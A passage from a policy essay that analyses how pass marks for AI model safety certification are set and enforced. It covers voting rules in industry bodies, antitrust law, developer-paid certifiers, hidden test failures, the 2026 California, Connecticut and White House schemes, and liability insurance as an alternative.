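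Legislatures revise rules slowly, but a law can leave the details to those who can update them faster. China, for example, has providers update the test questions. The limit on tolerable harm doesn't need to change as often as the questions, so a government could set the limit itself and let a technical body maintain the test.

Voters can remove a government that sets a bad limit, and courts can review what its agencies do. An industry body answers mainly to its members, and a private certifier to its customers and whoever licenses it. Even Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for private certifiers, accepts in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that only a government can set mandatory minimum requirements for everyone.

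### How a voting rule selects the mark

Members of an industry body want different marks, so the result depends on how they vote. Suppose a common mark makes customers trust AI more, and each unit of safety it requires raises every developer's revenue by 0.5. Customers do not switch between developers, and everything else is as in the three-developer example. A developer's profit is then 1 + 0.5s − s²/(2k), which is highest when s is half of k. The low-cost developer (k = 4) wants a mark of 2, the middle developer (k = 2) wants 1, and the high-cost developer (k = 1) wants 0.5.

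If the body raises the mark in small steps and every member has a veto, the mark will stop at 0.5, because the high-cost developer will block any further increase. Under majority voting it will stop at 1, where the middle developer joins the high-cost one in opposing any increase. If votes are weighted by size and the low-cost developer has more than half of them, the mark will be 2. The table counts the extra revenue as a transfer from customers, so it does not add to society's total.

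| Voting rule | Mark | Harm from the three models | Society's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every member has a veto | 0.5 | 7.5 | 0.08 |
| One vote each, majority decides | 1 | 6 | 0.93 |
| Low-cost developer has most votes | 2 | 3 | 1.30 |

The best mark for society would be 2.67, which would exclude the high-cost developer and give a total of 1.87. No member would propose it, because members count only their own costs and revenue, and most of the harm falls on other people.

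Whoever writes the proposal can also influence the result. If members must choose between a proposed mark and no mark, the high-cost developer will accept anything below 1 and the middle developer anything below 2. A low-cost developer that writes the proposal can therefore get a mark of almost 1 when everyone has a veto, and almost 2 when a majority decides.

In the earlier example where customers switch and trust plays no part, the middle and high-cost developers never gain from a mark, so either a veto or a majority vote would leave the industry without one. A low-cost developer that controlled the vote would choose a mark just above 2.45, which would drive out both rivals. Voting by size is therefore the riskiest rule for small developers. If votes followed the revenue figures given earlier, Anthropic would have about 600 votes for each of Z.ai's. Hassabis's plan for a board of independent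 experts would avoid a direct vote among competitors, but the board would still depend on the developers' money.

### When competitors agree on a standard

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A pass mark that developers choose jointly could do this by keeping a rival's product off the market. An agreement to hold back models that haven't reached the mark could also resemble a cartel's agreement to restrict output, even if the developers' motive is safety.

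The US Supreme Court considered such a vote in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). A maker of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wiring, had worked with others in the steel industry to pack a meeting of the association that wrote the national electrical code with new members, who voted down a proposal to approve plastic conduit. The Court held that the company was not immune from antitrust liability, although state and local governments routinely adopted the code as law. An AI standards body would be easier to defend if independent experts made its decisions on published evidence, and competitors could advise but not vote.

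Ball notes that developers could avoid duplicating safety research by sharing it, but might break antitrust law if they arranged this among themselves. He suggests that a government or a private governance body act as an intermediary. The mark's designers could use the same arrangement to collect confidential information about safety costs, provided the intermediary did not pass one company's figures to another.

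A mandatory mark set by a government largely avoids the antitrust problem, because developers can follow the law without making an agreement with their rivals. Companies can still lobby the government, and American law generally protects this even when the purpose is to hurt a competitor. Antitrust law therefore protects better against a private body captured by its largest members than against a captured regulator.

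### Certifiers that developers choose and pay

Independent evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they examine. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who promoted the state's new laws on AI auditors, called this a possible conflict of interest in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

Suppose a government licenses two certifiers and treats their certificates as equal. One requires a safety level of 2 and the other 1.41. In the original three-developer example, all three developers would choose the second certifier. The low-cost developer would save 0.25, the middle developer would save 0.50, and the high-cost developer could pass only there. Society's total would fall from 1.70 to 1.29, the same as if the government had set the mark at 1.41. The low-cost developer would choose the strict certifier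 only if the better certificate brought it more than 0.25 in extra revenue, which is unlikely for safeguards that protect strangers.

Fixing the mark by law would stop certifiers from competing over it openly, but they could still compete by testing less thoroughly. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares certifiers to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crash. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans. If an analyst refused to give a package the top rating, the bank could take it to a more compliant agency. The agencies had government approval, but any penalty would come years later and was never large enough to threaten their survival.

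A ban on payments that depend on the result does not solve this, because the certifier still wants the developer to hire it again. Suppose a certifier expects future profits of $20 million from each of five developers, and a developer that fails will go elsewhere. Failing one developer would lose the certifier $20 million, while losing its licence for wrongly passing a model would lose it $100 million. It therefore gains from a false pass unless the chance of discovery is at least 20 per cent. If an unsafe model has only a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster that exposes the mistake, the government would need to add a fine of $1.9 billion to deter the false pass. Scholl notes that the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of $745,000.

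A regulator can weaken this incentive by assigning certifiers itself, or by barring a developer from replacing its certifier for several years. It can also repeat a sample of the tests, which would raise the chance of discovery without waiting for a disaster. Licence withdrawal is a weaker threat when there are few certifiers, because the regulator may need all of them. Scholl says that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms for a similar reason.

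### Failures that nobody hears about

Developers that can keep failures secret can also exploit honest certifiers, by trying several and publishing only a pass. Each new certifier gives an unsafe model another chance to pass by luck, just as repeating a single test does. If each wrongly passes it 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a developer that tries ten has a 40 per cent chance of at least one pass.

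Certifiers may even profit when buyers cannot tell why a seller has shown no test result. Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, model a profit-maximising certifier and a seller of a good of unknown quality, who may give up more by selling a good product than a bad one. The certifier profits most when only some sellers learn their quality and the market sees only some of the results. A regulator that wanted the market to learn as much as possible would choose a less precise test that more sellers would take.

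A less precise test can reveal more if more developers take it. For example, if a precise test attracts four developers out of ten and the two that do badly don't publish their results, customers can't tell those two from the six that never took the test. If a coarser test attracts all ten, customers know that any developer that doesn't publish is hiding its result. In a process economists call unravelling, the developers with the best results publish them, those with the next best then publish to avoid suspicion, and eventually only the worst have no reason to publish.

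The result applies most directly to voluntary certificates for qualities that customers value. With a mandatory test, a regulator can require certifiers to register each assessment before it begins and report the result, including a failure, rather than wait for developers to publish.

### What the schemes of 2026 provide

California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets the state designate expert auditors, called independent verification organisations. The Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for designation by January 2028. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and measures, so two designated organisations could hold the same model to different standards. The agency must also convene working groups on standards, with safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies as members. The law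 contains no antitrust exemption for these groups, but helping a state agency reach its own decision carries less antitrust risk for competitors than setting a standard together.

SB 813 does not require anyone to have an audit. A developer that wants one may pay the market rate, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. If someone later sues over harm from the model, the fact that an audit took place is relevant to the case but doesn't decide it. An earlier version, collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have given developers more protection by having courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person could show otherwise.

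From January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who sells audits of the internal controls that state law requires for AI systems to join a public register. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may accept reasonable payment from the company they audit, but they may not audit their own work or negotiate for a job there during the audit. An earlier version would also have barred them from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards. Auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist. They give their report to the audited company and need not publish it, so the law does little about hidden failures.

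The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) creates a pilot, running from July 2027 to June 2030, in which the state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five verification organisations. Each applicant must propose an acceptable level for each risk, a way to measure that risk and a target for models to meet. The department then agrees minimum standards with each organisation separately. Unless the department requires the same target from every organisation, developers will be able to choose among different pass marks.

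A developer can use a Connecticut verification as evidence when a private party sues it for injury or property damage, but only for the harms the verification covered. The developer loses this benefit if it behaved recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a correction the verifier required. The verification is no defence against the state. The department can withdraw a verifier's approval if a verified model causes the harm it was meant to avoid and the verifier's methods were seriously deficient. This threat gives verifiers some reason to be careful, but it is weaker for rare disasters, for the reason given above.

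The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a voluntary agreement between President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reports that each company promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent committee of its board. The companies will also meet to set standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that they have no common auditor or testing method. Since any company can decline to follow a standard it dislikes, the meetings will probably produce roughly the same standards as if every member had a veto.

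| Scheme | Who writes the standard | Who picks and pays the certifier | What a pass confers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Certifiers propose their own measures, and the state sets criteria for certifiers | The developer picks and may pay | The audit counts as evidence in lawsuits over harm |
| AB 1405 | Auditors use recognised industry standards | The audited company may pay | No legal benefit of its own |
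| Connecticut pilot | Certifiers propose acceptable risks, and the state agrees minimum standards with each | Probably the developer | Evidence in some private lawsuits |
| White House accord | The companies, meeting together | Each company picks, but funding is unsettled | No legal benefit |

None of the four schemes sets a common pass mark that a model must reach before release. AB 1405 and the accord mainly concern a company's controls, and an auditor can find that these work as intended without deciding whether the model is safe enough. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly distinguishes confirming a developer's own assessment from testing the model's safety by different methods. A certifier applying a pass mark would need to do that testing.

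More may follow in California, where the governor asked a group of experts to recommend by November 2026 whether to require evaluators inside the leading companies and what should count as an adequate audit. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would go further than any of the four schemes. According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter amuse on X, the bill would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years to hire federally licensed verifiers. The verifiers would judge whether a company's safety framework, if followed, would keep catastrophic risk acceptable, so they would influence how strict the requirement was as well as check compliance. Representative Josh Gottheimer thinks private audits are not enough and wants mandatory government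 review of the most advanced models.

### Private governance or mandatory insurance

Ball, a fellow at Fathom when he wrote his proposal, wants to let developers choose oversight by a government-approved private body in return for protection from liability when customers misuse their models. Several bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking, and the government could compare the results. Nobody yet knows the best way to evaluate a frontier model, so there is a good argument for trying several methods at once. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article from Fathom in the Washington Examiner, describes verification as an independent crash test and argues that current transparency laws leave developers grading their own work.

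The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* replies that developers would typically choose and pay the verifiers under such schemes, which could give verifiers a financial reason to lower their standards. The essay says SB 813 failed, but California enacted it in amended form, without the protection from liability. Removing that protection makes a lenient certificate less valuable to developers, but also gives them less reason to seek any certificate.

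Competition between verifiers is easiest to defend when the government fixes the acceptable result and can soon see whether verified models achieve it. If one verifier's clients have twice as much fraud as another's, a year or two of records may reveal the difference. There would be no such record for a catastrophe that should happen less than once in a thousand years, so the government could discover a bad verifier too late.

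The Institute would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a risk pays for the mistake itself. Suppose an insurer provides $1 billion of cover for a disaster with a 1 per cent chance of happening each year. It needs an annual premium of $10 million to break even, before expenses. If it assumes a chance of only 0.5 per cent and charges $5 million to compete, it will lose $5 million a year on average. In another essay, the Institute for Law & AI adds that insurers want safer customers because lower risks let them cut premiums and win business. Once they have sold a policy, they also gain from any further reduction in risk.

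The incentive is weaker for a rare catastrophe. The insurer that charges too little has a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without a claim, and in that time it may take customers from more careful rivals. If the disaster causes $100 billion of harm, the insurer bears only 1 per cent of the loss, because it provided only $1 billion of cover. Trout also pointed out that insurers gain little from preventing harm for which their customers are not liable.

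Insurers may also lack the information to judge the risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that they can't see which models their customers use or whether the claimed controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers still did not develop a way to verify their customers' security. A law that required AI developers to buy insurance could also require them to give the insurer's evaluators access. This would be better than having evaluators work for the developer, because the insurer pays for their mistakes.

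Insurance is more promising for frequent, moderately costly harms than for catastrophes. For catastrophic risks, a public authority could set the pass mark and hire private evaluators itself, paying them from a compulsory levy on developers. Developers would still pay for the tests, but they could not reward a lenient evaluator with another contract.
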